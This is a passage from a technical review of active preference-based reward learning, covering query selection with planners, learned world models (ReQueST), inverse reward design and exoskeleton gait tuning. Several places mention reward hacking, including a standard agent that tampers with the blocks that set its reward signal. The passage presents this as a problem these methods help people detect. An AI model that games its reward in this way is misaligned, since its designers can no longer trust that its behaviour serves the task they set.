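The two strategies won almost equally often, but for different reasons. The pool controller won 101 times, 66 by settling sooner and 35 after a tie in settling time. The synthesis controller won 98 times, 37 by settling sooner and 61 after a tie. It was slower but gentler, with an average peak force of 0.69 in the tied cases, compared with 1.16 for the 300-label controller.

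The number of questions also somewhat understates how many a person would have to answer. In every round the system trained two controllers, one from a random starting point and one from the previous solution, and kept the one with the better worst-case settling time on ten test states. El Hasnaouy and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a person would have to make this choice. Twenty rounds would then take 40 answers, or 60 including the first 20, still far fewer than 300.

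They also warn that their synthesis strategy lacks exploration and can get stuck. The latest controller always supplies one of the two options, and the other comes from the original ten or from earlier versions of the latest controller. If the person would much prefer a behaviour that none of these shows, the search may never reach it. The pool did better in this study, but the method it was compared with didn't optimise its questions, so the result is weak evidence about how lists compare with continuous search in general.

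### The price of a planner

Each candidate reward function requires solving a planning problem. For the air-taxi landings, the planner had to find the best action in each of 48,000 states, twice per question. The driving system of Katz, Maleki and colleagues needs twenty trajectory searches per question, ten for each option. In the corridor, 20 questions took 40 hours, or two hours each, which is too long for anyone to wait. The neural-network version of the method took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the simpler methods, because it trained three extra policies.

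Wilde and colleagues avoided the wait by solving the planning problems for their 200 drives in advance. But a fixed set of reward functions soon becomes too coarse. If every answer ruled out half of them, fewer than two would remain after seven questions. This may be why information gain, with its much larger pool, caught up at the end of the standard driving task.

Planners can also return poor trajectories. This sometimes happened with L-BFGS, so Wilde and colleagues compared each drive it returned with a stored list and used a stored drive if it had a higher reward. Lindner and colleagues did the same. Katz, Maleki and colleagues took the best of 10,000 trajectories for the final drives in their study.

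Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, object that the regret score requires an efficient planner for any reward function. They also point out that it implicitly asks the person to choose between two reward functions, which other systems do openly. Their alternative measures how similarly two reward functions behave, such as whether they rank a set of representative trajectories in the same way. The system asks the question whose answer should leave the remaining plausible reward functions most alike on that measure, which it can compute from the existing belief samples without planning. With simulated answers, this score beat information gain in all three test settings, but it does not specify where the trajectories come from.

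### Behaviour that is never optimal

The system only shows behaviour that is optimal for at least one of the reward functions it samples, however many it samples. Suppose the traffic in the earlier example also allows a drive with features (4.3, 3), between the fast and the moderate one. This drive beats the moderate drive only when a is above 0.77, and the fast drive only when a is below 0.59. No value of a meets both conditions, so the drive is never the best and no planner would return it.

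The three optimal drives allow three comparisons, and the owner is indifferent at a = 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, depending on the pair. None of these comparisons helps much to distinguish an owner with a = 0.7 from one with a = 0.95. Comparing the missing drive with the moderate one would help, because the two owners would prefer different options.

The distinction doesn't matter on this road, since both owners want the fast drive, but it could matter on another. Wilde and colleagues tested how well the error in one scene predicted the error in others. When they moved the other car's starting position, the correlation was 0.92, and with more features it was 0.80. For the mobile robot they found no correlation between routes, because learning about the zones on one route reveals little about those on another. Lindner and colleagues also warn that their method aims at a good policy in a single environment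 and may not produce a reward function that works elsewhere.

Some consequences may never appear in the queries. If every sampled reward function penalises collisions heavily, none of the optimised drives will include a crash, and the system can't learn how much worse the owner finds a crash than leaving the road. The strange pair that maximised information gain did compare those two outcomes.

Optimised drives can still reveal preferences that the reward function leaves out. Katz and colleagues used the answers in their study to train a neural network as an extra feature. This feature improved predictions of choices for 14 of the 15 participants, by 2% to 21%, although the system had optimised the drives for the hand-written features alone. The 75 test pairs were also optimised for those features, so the improvement might not carry over to other kinds of driving.

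## Hypothetical behaviour generated by a learned world model

The planners and gradient searches described so far need a simulator, and for many machines nobody has written one. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, train a simulator on recorded behaviour and then search it for trajectories to show a person. Their method, ReQueST, lets the person judge an accident that has happened only inside the simulator. It is difficult to keep the synthesised trajectories realistic enough for the person to judge.

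Here, people watch one trajectory and label every step as good, unsafe or neutral, so a 50-step clip takes 50 labels. They don't compare pairs, though Reddy and colleagues say comparisons could work too, and a later method uses them.

### Searching a learned simulator

ReQueST first lets the agent act at random and records what happens. From these recordings it trains a world model, which is a simulator made of neural networks. One part compresses each state into a short vector, called a latent state, and can decode that vector back into a state. In Car Racing, a video game seen from above, it turns an image of 12,288 numbers into 32. Another part predicts the next state from the current state and action. Together they assign a probability to any trajectory τ:

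p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The reward function is also a neural network, so there are no hand-picked features. ReQueST trains four networks on the same labels from different random starting points. Each one predicts the probability that a step is good, unsafe or neutral. ReQueST averages the four predictions and gives each category a fixed reward, which in Car Racing is 10 for good, −1 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. Disagreement among the four networks replaces the belief as the measure of uncertainty.

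To synthesise a query, the system maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is a query score, log p(τ) is the plausibility term, and λ sets how much plausibility counts. Every part is differentiable, so the system can adjust the latent states and actions by gradient ascent, much as Sadigh's system did with known equations of motion. Working with latent states shrinks the search. A 50-step Car Racing clip has 1,782 adjustable numbers, compared with more than 600,000 if the system adjusted the images directly.

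ReQueST uses four query scores and synthesises one trajectory for each before it retrains the networks.

The uncertainty score measures how far each network's prediction p_i is from the average prediction p̄, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Averaged over the networks, this equals

H(p̄) − average of H(p_i)

which is the information gain of a single label, with four networks in place of a thousand sampled weight vectors. (Reddy and colleagues mention mutual information as an alternative they didn't try, but for one label the two are the same.)

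The second score is the predicted reward. It is used to find behaviour that the networks rate highly, so the person can catch mistakes. If the agent would earn a high predicted reward by doing something useless, which researchers call reward hacking, the person sees this before anyone deploys the agent.

The third score is the predicted reward with its sign reversed. It is used to find the worst behaviour, because unsafe steps are usually rare in the training data. The fourth score is higher for trajectories further from those the person has already labelled. This helps early on, when disagreement between the networks doesn't reliably show what they have yet to learn.

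### What ordinary experience leaves out

Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem, in which a train driver can switch tracks to hit fewer people, to illustrate the need for unusual queries. One possible reward function counts deaths, and another penalises actively diverting the train towards someone. The two agree when one track is empty or when the current track has fewer people on it. They disagree only in the rare case where the current track has more people but the other track also has some, and a pool of ordinary journeys might never include that case.

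The ReQueST experiments covered three tasks, each with three random seeds and a simulated person who labelled steps using the true reward function. In two of the tasks, the test situations differed from those in training.

| Task | What a query shows | Training and test | Best λ | Score whose removal hurt most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | One image | Digits 5–9, then 0–4 | Intermediate | Uncertainty |
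| Navigation on a square map | One position | Start in opposite corners | 0 | Uncertainty |
| Car Racing | A 50-step clip | The same | Infinite | Low predicted reward |

The main baselines took their queries from real experience in the training environment. One followed the policy that was best for the current reward model, and the other acted at random.

ReQueST differed most from the baselines in the navigation task, where the agent has to reach a goal region without entering a trap. In training the agent starts far from the trap, and neither baseline learned to recognise a single unsafe position. When the baselines were tested with the agent starting near the trap, it got caught 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model recognised every unsafe position and the agent never entered the trap. The first demonstrations also led up and to the right, so the networks predicted high rewards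 beyond the goal, in the far corner. ReQueST corrected this by synthesising positions there, which the simulated person labelled neutral.

The random baseline had little chance of finding the trap. The agent moves at most 0.01 per step on a 1-by-1 map, and steps in random directions mostly cancel out, so 1,000 of them typically take it no more than about 0.3 from where it began. The random controls in the earlier driving example cancel out in the same way.

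In Car Racing, the baselines' clips lacked variety and seldom showed the car leaving the road. When ReQueST searched for low predicted reward, it produced clips of the car driving off the road as quickly as possible, and the reward model learned less well without these clips. Across the tasks, ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines.

Some of these conditions favoured ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues wrote the navigation task's dynamics by hand, so that task tests the search but not the learned simulator. They also trained the digit generator on all ten digits, so it could already generate the five that were missing from the baselines' data. When the test situations in these two tasks matched the training ones, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse, so real experience is a good source of queries if the agent will face similar situations.

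Only some of ReQueST's gains came from the search. Another experiment compared it with a baseline that drew random samples from the generator (random images, random map positions, or clips made with random actions). ReQueST was clearly better in Car Racing, but in the other two tasks its main advantage was faster learning. So in navigation, much of the benefit over real experience came from being able to put the agent anywhere on the map.

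Reddy and colleagues didn't test the obvious middle course of drawing many samples from the generator, scoring them all and showing the best. This would be easy for navigation, because a grid of 10,000 positions covers the map at a spacing of 0.01, and four small networks could score them all almost instantly.

### How plausible should a query be?

With λ = 0, the search can choose each latent state freely, so a car may jump between frames, and only the decoder keeps the images realistic. At the other extreme, which Reddy and colleagues label λ = ∞, the search chooses only the starting state and the actions, and the world model computes everything that follows. The actors in the clip can behave strangely, but only in ways the model predicts could happen.

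The navigation task was designed to need λ = 0, because each query is a single move from a fixed starting position and no realistic move can reach the trap. Even a small λ might have prevented a jump to the trap. If the dynamics give each move a standard deviation of 0.01, a jump of 0.5 lowers log p by 1,250, while the uncertainty score can't exceed about 1.1 in the same units. The jump is then worthwhile only if λ is below about 0.0009.

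For digits, an intermediate λ worked best. In Car Racing, the fully constrained search did best, which makes sense because training and test were alike and implausible clips are hard to interpret. Reddy and colleagues report that the free search produced incomprehensible clips there even when λ was high. A penalty on implausibility wasn't enough for long sequences of images, so they had to build plausibility into the search by starting each clip from a real recorded state and changing how the search represented the following states.

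The plausibility term also depends on the world model being accurate. If the model wrongly predicts that a car can pass through a barrier, log p(τ) won't penalise a clip in which it does, and a search for extreme rewards may well find such errors. People could correct the model as well as the reward. *RENEW* (2026) trains world models on judgements about which of two predictions is closer to the truth. Learning a simple model from scratch this way took about a million labels from an automatic judge to match training on 1,000 recorded transitions. When repairing an existing model, 1,600 labels were enough to reduce its prediction error in the regions most open to exploitation.

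### The blur between a 5 and a 7

Baum and Lang first tested query synthesis on artificial functions, where a program can label any input correctly. Query learning worked on the larger functions, where ordinary training had used 150 hours of computing and produced networks that fitted only 90% of the data. In their 1992 experiment with handwritten characters, people had to label the inputs instead, and the method failed because a typical query was a blur midway between a 5 and a 7. The algorithm searched for the boundary between the two classes, where the most informative inputs are often the hardest for people to label.

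Reddy and colleagues' simulated people resemble the artificial functions. For the digits, the simulated person is a program that labels any image by comparing it with labelled examples, so it labels a blur just as it labels a clear 7. The sweep over λ therefore shows which queries help the reward model when every query gets an answer, but not which queries real people could answer.

The plausibility term may not discourage the blur. For digits, it measures how close an image's latent vector is to the centre of a bell-shaped distribution in eight dimensions. A typical vector has a squared length of about 8, while the point halfway between two typical, unrelated vectors has a squared length of about 4. The halfway point therefore gets a higher plausibility score than either original. (The printed formula lacks a minus sign and would favour vectors far from the centre, which must be a misprint.)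 The decoder may still turn this point into a clean digit, and Reddy and colleagues describe their uncertainty queries as ambiguous but coherent. A coherent image is better than a random-looking blur, but one that could equally be a 5 or a 7 is still hard to label.

In Car Racing, where the danger is a meaningless sequence of frames, plausibility is a better answer to the problem Baum and Lang raised. If the world model generates the frames, a person can probably see whether the car is on the road. But a realistic clip can still show a borderline case that is hard to judge. Avoiding such cases requires an answer model that predicts when people will be unsure, as in the work on easy questions by Bıyık and colleagues.

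### Trying it with people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced all the simulated data with data from paid contractors. Their agent has to eat three apples in a three-dimensional arena, which it sees from its own viewpoint. It can fall off the edge of the arena in one version, and in another it can knock blocks whose positions determine the reward signal that an ordinary learning agent receives.

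Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, and Rahtz and colleagues trained the world model on the recordings. Contractors, working one at a time, then spent a total of ten hours judging clips generated by the model, drawing a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The system made another 200 by backpropagating the predicted reward through the world model and adjusting the actions, aiming for high reward in half the clips and low reward in the other half.

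In the version with the edge, training this way led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and all of them came from contractors' mistakes while exploring. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average. The standard agent ate all three, but fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. In the version with the blocks, the standard agent mostly tampered with them, and only the ReQueST agent could do the task.

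People can therefore judge synthesised clips well enough to train an agent. But Rahtz and colleagues used only the two reward scores and left out uncertainty, so their contractors rarely faced the kind of query that Baum and Lang's volunteers could not answer. Their search was also the fully constrained kind, which adjusts only actions.

The study doesn't show how much the synthesised clips helped, because it has no agent trained on random clips alone. Performance levelled off at about 250 curves from a mixture of both kinds, which suggests the last few hundred clips of either kind added little.

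A variant with ReQueST's original three labels did badly. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had almost no data to learn the task from. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the gradient search also had trouble, because a small change to the actions rarely changes whether the agent eats an apple. A search guided by predicted reward can't make up for a first batch that has so few examples of the important event.

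Their method also depends on people recognising danger in time. An agent near a cliff edge is visibly in danger, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor looks safe until it lets go. The world model learns only from safe exploration, so its training data may not include a falling cup.

### A pool left over from planning

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) keeps the learned simulator but returns to comparisons and a finite pool. The agent plans with the cross-entropy method. It draws a batch of random action sequences, simulates them in the learned model, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them. After several rounds, the sequences cluster around a good plan.

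Liu and colleagues build the pool from these trajectories, most of which the planner would otherwise discard. They save some from every round, because those in the last round are too alike to compare. The system scores pairs from the pool by information gain, using an ensemble of reward networks to represent its belief, and asks about the highest-scoring pairs. The pool needs no extra simulation, and unlike the fixed set of 500,000 random pairs, it changes as the reward model improves. A person gives one answer per pair instead of a label for every step.

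Liu and colleagues compared their method with PEBBLE, which takes its comparisons from the agent's real experience. In a simple maze, each method used 60 queries.

| Method | Real runs before the first question | Real runs while learning | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 81% |
| PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% |
| Planner pool | 1,000 | 24 | 56% |
| Planner pool | 1,000 | 30 | 100% |
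| Planner pool and two demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 100% |

The paper emphasises the small number of runs during learning, but its method needs 1,030 runs in total, compared with 350 for PEBBLE. The learned simulator requires fewer runs than PEBBLE only if several people use it. If both methods can reuse their first phase, the totals become equal after five users.

The planner pool's advantage was clearer when the agent saw the maze only as images. After 1,000 questions, PEBBLE never reached the goal, even with 8,300 real runs. The planner pool succeeded 25% of the time with 2,800 runs, and 69% of the time when the agent also had ten demonstrations. In a simulated task where a robot scratches a person's itch, the planner pool earned a higher average reward after 80 questions (−26.9 compared with −46.1).

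The simulated people in these experiments made no mistakes and skipped pairs in which neither option was clearly better. Liu and colleagues didn't try random pairs from the same pool, or synthesised pairs, so the results are stronger evidence for learning a simulator than for this way of choosing questions.

### Generated images, edited trajectories and human players

More recent work uses large generative models to produce the options. In *PRIMT* (2025), a language model writes varied trajectories before training begins. Later, when one trajectory clearly wins a comparison, the language model produces variants that differ from it in only a few steps. If a variant would lose, the edited steps are probably why the original won. A random pool is unlikely to contain two long trajectories that match so closely.

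*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that learns a person's taste in pictures. Each option is a prompt, which a diffusion model turns into a picture. With a vocabulary of 1,000 phrases, there are 10³⁰ possible ten-phrase prompts, too many to list. The system therefore searches over the probability of using each phrase at each position, which takes only 10,000 numbers per option. The paper proves that, with a fixed vocabulary and a simplified measure of information, this search has no local peaks lower than the best one.

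The simplification replaces the person's unknown choice probabilities with equal ones, so the system can plan all its queries before it receives any answers, but it can't adapt them to those answers. The method needed fewer queries than random selection, but in the tests of personal style a language model answered in place of a person, so the result is weak evidence of whether people find the pictures easy to compare. *CRED* did include a user study, in which participants rated its method above existing ones.

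Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, drop the search for queries. They object that ReQueST keeps a person waiting in a long loop while it optimises each new trajectory, and that Liu and colleagues' planner adds more computation. In their method, a person plays Car Racing inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, free to crash. The system then draws pairs of clips from that play uniformly at random and asks which clip is better and why.

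The reason changes how strongly the answer affects the reward model. If the person prefers a clip because the other was unsafe, training might use a target preference probability of 1, and otherwise 0.75. The model meets the 0.75 target when the clips' rewards differ by about 1.1, but with a target of 1, training keeps increasing the difference.

In experiments with real users, letting a person generate the trajectories took significantly less computation than the other strategies and sometimes led to better driving. Giving safety reasons could make the driving safer, though it sometimes reduced performance. The pool of trajectories works without a query score because the player supplies the variety, including crashes that random actions or cautious recordings might miss, but it will still lack any danger the player doesn't think to try.

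## Asking a designer to choose among reward functions

People who build AI systems often write a reward function, watch what the agent does, change a weight and try again. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns this trial and error into a series of queries. In each query, the designer is given a limited set of reward functions and picks the one that makes the agent behave best. A reward function with 20 features has only 20 weights, however long the trajectories are, so the space to search is fairly small. But each candidate still requires solving a planning problem.

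### A stated reward function as evidence

The method builds on an approach that *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced. The approach treats the reward function a designer writes, called the proxy, as evidence about the one the designer has in mind, but only for the environment in which the designer tried it. Suppose a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. The proxy's weight on lava tells us nothing about what the designer wants, because any weight would have produced the same behaviour in the tests.

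Let φ(v) be the average features of the agent's behaviour when it optimises the proxy v in the training environment. If the true weights are w, the designer writes v with probability

p(v | w) = exp(β w·φ(v)) / Σ exp(β w·φ(u))

where the sum covers every proxy u that the designer could have written, and β controls how reliably the designer picks a good one. Bayes' rule then gives a belief about w, as it did for comparisons of drives.

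The sum is the difficult part to compute because each term requires the system to plan for another proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, for example with a finite sample of proxies. In their grid world, a robot that planned for the worst case among the plausible reward functions avoided the lava. It would also have avoided a pot of gold if it had never seen one, and the researchers expected to need follow-up queries to the designer.

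### Alice and the red-eye flight

In the example that Mindermann and colleagues use, Alice is designing an agent that books flights. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. These three flights fit their story:

| Price | Stops | Overnight | Cost to Alice, including inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | Yes | $14 |
| $7 | 0 | Yes | $10 |
| $8 | 1 | No | $13 |

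Alice first penalises only the price, and the agent buys the $6 flight. When she adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, the agent buys the $7 flight, and she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights. If the agent later finds two nonstop flights, an overnight one for $6 and a daytime one for $7, it will buy the overnight one, even though Alice would prefer the daytime one.

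Inverse reward design alone can't fix this. Even if the system knew exactly how much Alice dislikes stops, any overnight penalty below $6 would make the $7 flight the best of the three.

The system therefore offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One penalises only the price and buys the $6 flight. The other also has an overnight penalty of 3 and buys the $8 flight. Both flights are worse than the one she already has, but she prefers the $8 flight, which implies that avoiding a night in the air is worth more than $2 to her. (This assumes she makes no mistake. With β = 0.5, the value in the experiments, and rewards in dollars, she would choose the $8 flight only 62% of the time.)

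The planner-based methods described earlier offer only behaviour that is best under some plausible reward function. Here the system has learned that Alice dislikes stops, but it deliberately offers her two reward functions that leave out stops so that it can query her about behaviour that is not best under any plausible reward function.

With two options, the formula reduces to the logistic answer model, where β times the difference between the average features replaces ψ. Choosing between two reward functions is then the same as comparing the behaviours they produce, so Alice never needs to look at the weights.

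### Choosing the set

In a discrete query, the designer picks from a finite set of K reward functions. Before the first question, the system draws a pool of 100 reward functions uniformly at random and plans once for each. To build a query, it starts with one random reward function from the pool, tries adding each of the others, keeps the one that gives the highest information gain, and repeats until it has K.

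For sets of five, this takes about 400 evaluations, compared with about 75 million for scoring every possible set. None of these evaluations requires planning. The system estimates information gain from 5,000 samples of the belief, so each question needs about 500,000 inner products, which take very little compute.

A pool of a hundred reward functions can be enough for a space of 20 dimensions. Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so a small pool can still contain most of the behaviours. The pool limits only what the system can ask. In the experiments, the belief covers a million candidate reward functions, and each answer updates the belief about all of them.

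### Tuning the weights that stay fixed

In a feature query, the designer sets the weights of a few features while the system fixes the others. Mindermann and colleagues imagine a screen with a slider for each free weight, where the designer can watch the agent's behaviour change as she moves the sliders. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) had earlier used the same term for questions about features, asked to supplement trajectory comparisons.

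Suppose the price penalty is 1, the system fixes the stop penalty at 0, and Alice controls the overnight penalty. The agent buys the $6 flight until she raises the overnight penalty above 2, when it switches to the $8 flight and she is happy with the choice. If the system fixes the stop penalty at 5 instead, the agent buys the $7 flight until the overnight penalty reaches 6, and she is happy with that flight. The weight the system fixes therefore determines which flights she compares.

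The system has to choose both the free features and the values of the fixed weights. It picks the free features greedily from a list of 20. The fixed weights are continuous, and there are 19 of them if one feature is free, so the system tunes them using gradients.

In the flight example, any fixed stop penalty below 1 makes Alice compare the $6 and $8 flights, and any above 1 makes her compare the $7 and $8 flights. If the agent always bought the flight with the highest reward, the score would therefore be flat apart from sudden jumps, and its gradient would be zero almost everywhere. The researchers instead use a planner that usually, but not always, takes the best action, so that behaviour changes smoothly with the weights. The search still ran into local optima. Starting it from the best of a small random search improved the results considerably, and random search alone worked reasonably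 well.

Information gain is also hard to compute exactly for a continuous slider, so during the search the system allows only nine values if one weight is free, five per weight if two are free, and three per weight if three are free. Alice can still answer on a finer scale.

With one free feature, each candidate query requires planning for nine settings. The search uses 20 random starts and 20 gradient steps. If each start and each step requires a full evaluation, the search solves 360 planning problems for each possible free feature and 7,200 for one question. A discrete query needs no new planning. In these small environments, a feature query took at most a few seconds on one graphics processor. With a planner that takes one second per reward function, the same query would take two hours.

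A version that needs less computation sets all the fixed weights to zero and optimises only the choice of feature. With one free weight, this leaves only 20 × 9 = 180 planning problems, which the system can solve in advance and reuse. However, an agent whose reward depends only on price buys the cheapest flight whether the penalty is 1 or 9. With an ideal planner, only the sign of the free weight would matter, so most of the nine settings would be duplicates. This probably explains part of the benefit of tuning the fixed weights.

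### Two meanings of "discrete"

A query is called discrete if the designer chooses from a finite set of options, even if the optimiser searched a continuous space to find them. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) offers the designer a discrete query of five reward functions, but builds it by drawing random weight vectors one at a time and adjusting each by gradient to increase the information gain.

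| | Optimiser searches a list | Optimiser searches a continuum |
|---|---|---|
| Person picks from a few options | Sets chosen from the pool of 100 | Liampas's sets of five; Sadigh's synthesised drives |
| Person sets a weight | Feature queries with the other weights at zero | Feature queries with tuned fixed weights |

The earlier computational argument for enumeration concerns the columns of this table, but how easily a person can answer depends more on the rows. Good results with "discrete queries" may therefore not be evidence for searching a list.

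### Regret in new environments

Mindermann and colleagues tested the queries on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent chose among 100 flights with 20 random features each. In the other, "Chilly World", it moved around a 10 × 10 grid with walls and 20 objects, where it was meant to approach hot objects and avoid cold ones. The system asked 20 questions in one training environment. The main measure was test regret, the true reward the agent loses in 100 new environments by planning with the average reward function under its belief. The researchers plot test regret as curves but don't give numerical values.

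They first compared random sets of 2, 10 and 50 reward functions with ordinary inverse reward design, in which the designer chooses from all 10,000 candidates. They repeated the ordinary version 20 times, although a designer would normally do it only once. Larger sets gave lower regret after the first question, but small sets gave lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions.

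The flight example suggests why. If the agent always buys its favourite flight, Alice's choice from all the reward functions reveals at most which of 100 flights is best for her. That is 6.6 bits, but identifying one of 10,000 reward functions takes 13.3. Repeating the same question only averages out her mistakes, whereas questions with small sets make her rank flights she would never buy.

With sets of five, greedy selection from the pool did much better than random sets and ordinary inverse reward design. Its advantage over random sets grew on later questions, probably because a random set rarely addresses the little uncertainty that remains. It also matched a search over 10,000 random sets, which needs about 25 times as many evaluations.

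For feature queries with one free weight, choosing the feature actively worked better than choosing it at random, and also tuning the fixed weights improved results further. Setting the fixed weights to zero instead takes less computation and still gave good results.

The researchers compared the two kinds of query by adding up the regret after every question, a measure that favors fast learning. Larger discrete sets did better, up to the maximum size of ten. In a version of the paper that uses food shopping instead of flights, Mindermann and colleagues found that feature queries with one free weight matched discrete sets of ten in Chilly World and sets of five in the shopping task. Adding a second free weight let them match sets of ten in the shopping task but hardly helped in Chilly World.

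This is less impressive than it sounds because the search treats a single slider as nine options, so an answer can provide at most log₂ 9 = 3.2 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a set of ten and 2.3 for a set of five. A slider's main appeal is that nine settings of one weight should be easier to judge than ten unrelated reward functions. The experiments couldn't test this because they simulated the designer with the same formula that the system used for inference and assumed that larger sets were no harder to answer.

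Queries about simple reward functions can also reveal complicated ones. In another experiment, the true reward was quadratic, with hundreds of terms for interactions between features, but every query used linear reward functions. The feature queries still worked well because the system learns from the behaviour the reward functions produce, not from their weights. When the system wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident but had high regret, so a designer can't take its confidence as a sign that the agent is safe to deploy.

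### More than one environment

A single training environment, like a pool of drives on an empty road, can't reveal how Alice feels about something that never appears in it.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) addresses this without queries. The designer writes a separate proxy for each of several environments, and the method treats the proxies as independent evidence about one true reward function. The designer also doesn't need to find a single proxy that works in every environment.

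Liampas instead asks the same query in several environments and lets the designer answer separately in each. In a simulated 12 × 12 grid world, the single-environment method came close to the best performance after about 50 questions, but never fully identified the true reward function. With several environments, the system identified it after one to six queries. Each query needed an answer for every environment, so this took 10 to 30 answers, which is still a saving but a smaller one than the number of queries suggests. A version that asked for one overall answer per query failed, and its belief never settled on a single reward function.

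The comparison is a little unfair to the original method. Liampas did not have enough computing power for feature queries or the better ways of choosing discrete queries, and used the same simpler search for both methods.

### Can designers answer?

Liampas also simulated the designer and notes that a reward function is very hard to judge from its weights alone. A real designer would need to see the resulting trajectories.

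Later studies have tested real people on similar tasks. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between reward functions on behalf of another person, with different kinds of assistance. One kind was a score for how well a reward function agrees with that person's preferences over trajectories. They worked in a modified version of Hungry-Thirsty, a small simulated world in which earlier research had found that practitioners struggle to design rewards. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting the weights themselves, which is closer to a feature query, and measured both their success and their mental workload. These studies evaluate a feedback score rather than the choice of queries, so it is still unknown how accurately people answer Mindermann's two kinds of query.

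*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has people judge trajectories instead of reward functions once the designer has written a proxy reward. The system trains an agent on the proxy. A person then compares the agent's trajectories with those of a supplied reference policy, and the system lowers the reward only where the proxy set it too high.

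## Walking gaits for an exoskeleton, chosen on a grid and along lines

Atalante is a powered leg exoskeleton that the company Wandercraft makes to help people with paralysis walk. A few parameters, such as step length and step duration, describe each of its gaits, and engineers compute a library of stable gaits in advance because computing one takes a long time. The wearer can compare two gaits by walking in each. A system can consider every gait on a grid when there are one or two parameters, but not when there are six. The difficulty is more in computing a belief about the wearer's preferences across the grid than in scoring so many queries.

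### A belief over functions

A linear reward is a poor model of comfort. If step length has a positive weight, the longest step is always best, and if the weight is negative, the shortest is, so no weight describes somebody who likes medium steps. The exoskeleton studies instead use a Gaussian process, which is a belief over whole functions. For any finite set of gaits, it gives their rewards a joint normal distribution. Each gait then has an estimate and an uncertainty, and nearby gaits have correlated rewards. A common formula for the correlation is

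k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where the length scale ℓ controls how quickly it fades with distance. If ℓ is 2 cm, the rewards of a 12 cm and a 13 cm step have a correlation of 0.88, so learning that someone likes the first also raises the estimate for the second. For a 12 cm and an 18 cm step the correlation is only 0.01.

Bayes' rule updates this belief after each comparison, using the logistic answer model or a similar formula based on the normal curve. The exact result is no longer a normal distribution, so these systems approximate it with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature at that peak. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) points out that the function remains quite uncertain even at points the person has tried, because a comparison never measures a reward directly.

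### Drawing functions on a grid

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) introduced CoSpar in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*. CoSpar draws a function at random from its belief. The function assigns a number to every gait on the grid, and the person walks in the gait with the highest number. They then say whether they liked it more than the previous gait, and CoSpar updates its belief and draws again.

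CoSpar therefore chooses each gait with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best one under the current belief. Early trials vary widely, and later ones cluster around the gaits the person seems to like. Dueling posterior sampling, described earlier, works similarly, but it needs a planner to find the best behaviour for each sampled reward function, while CoSpar only has to find the largest number on a list.

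The wearer can also suggest an improvement, such as a slightly longer step, which the system treats as a preference for the changed gait. In simulations with 100 random two-parameter functions on a 30 × 30 grid, these suggestions always helped. Learning was slowest when the system drew a new pair of gaits for every question, because 150 trials then gave only 75 comparisons, while comparing each gait with the previous one gives 149.

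Three able-bodied people then tried the method on 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. After 20 trials, each person ranked the gaits that the system rated highest, average and lowest, without knowing which was which. All three rankings matched the system's. Random rankings would all match with a probability of 1 in 216, though telling a favourite gait from the worst one is a fairly easy test. One of them repeated the experiment with two parameters at a time, on grids of 150 and 90 gaits, and the rankings again agreed with the learned preferences.

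### Why six parameters are too many

To sample a reward function over the whole grid, CoSpar needs a matrix of the covariances between the gaits' rewards, with one row and one column per gait. The table assumes ten values for each parameter and eight bytes for each matrix entry.

| Parameters | Gaits on the grid | Numbers in the matrix | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 80 kilobytes |
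| 4 | 10,000 | 100 million | 0.8 gigabytes |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 trillion | 8 terabytes |

The time for standard matrix operations grows faster still, roughly with the cube of the number of gaits. A million gaits would require about 10¹⁸ operations, which would take about 30 years at a billion operations per second, and the system has to repeat them after every answer.

The driving systems described earlier could score 500,000 pairs in seconds because their belief covered only a few weights, no matter how long the list was. In CoSpar, each gait added to the grid adds a dimension to the belief. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) timed CoSpar in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* and found the wait inconvenient with four parameters and the method unusable with five or more.

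### A random line through the best gait

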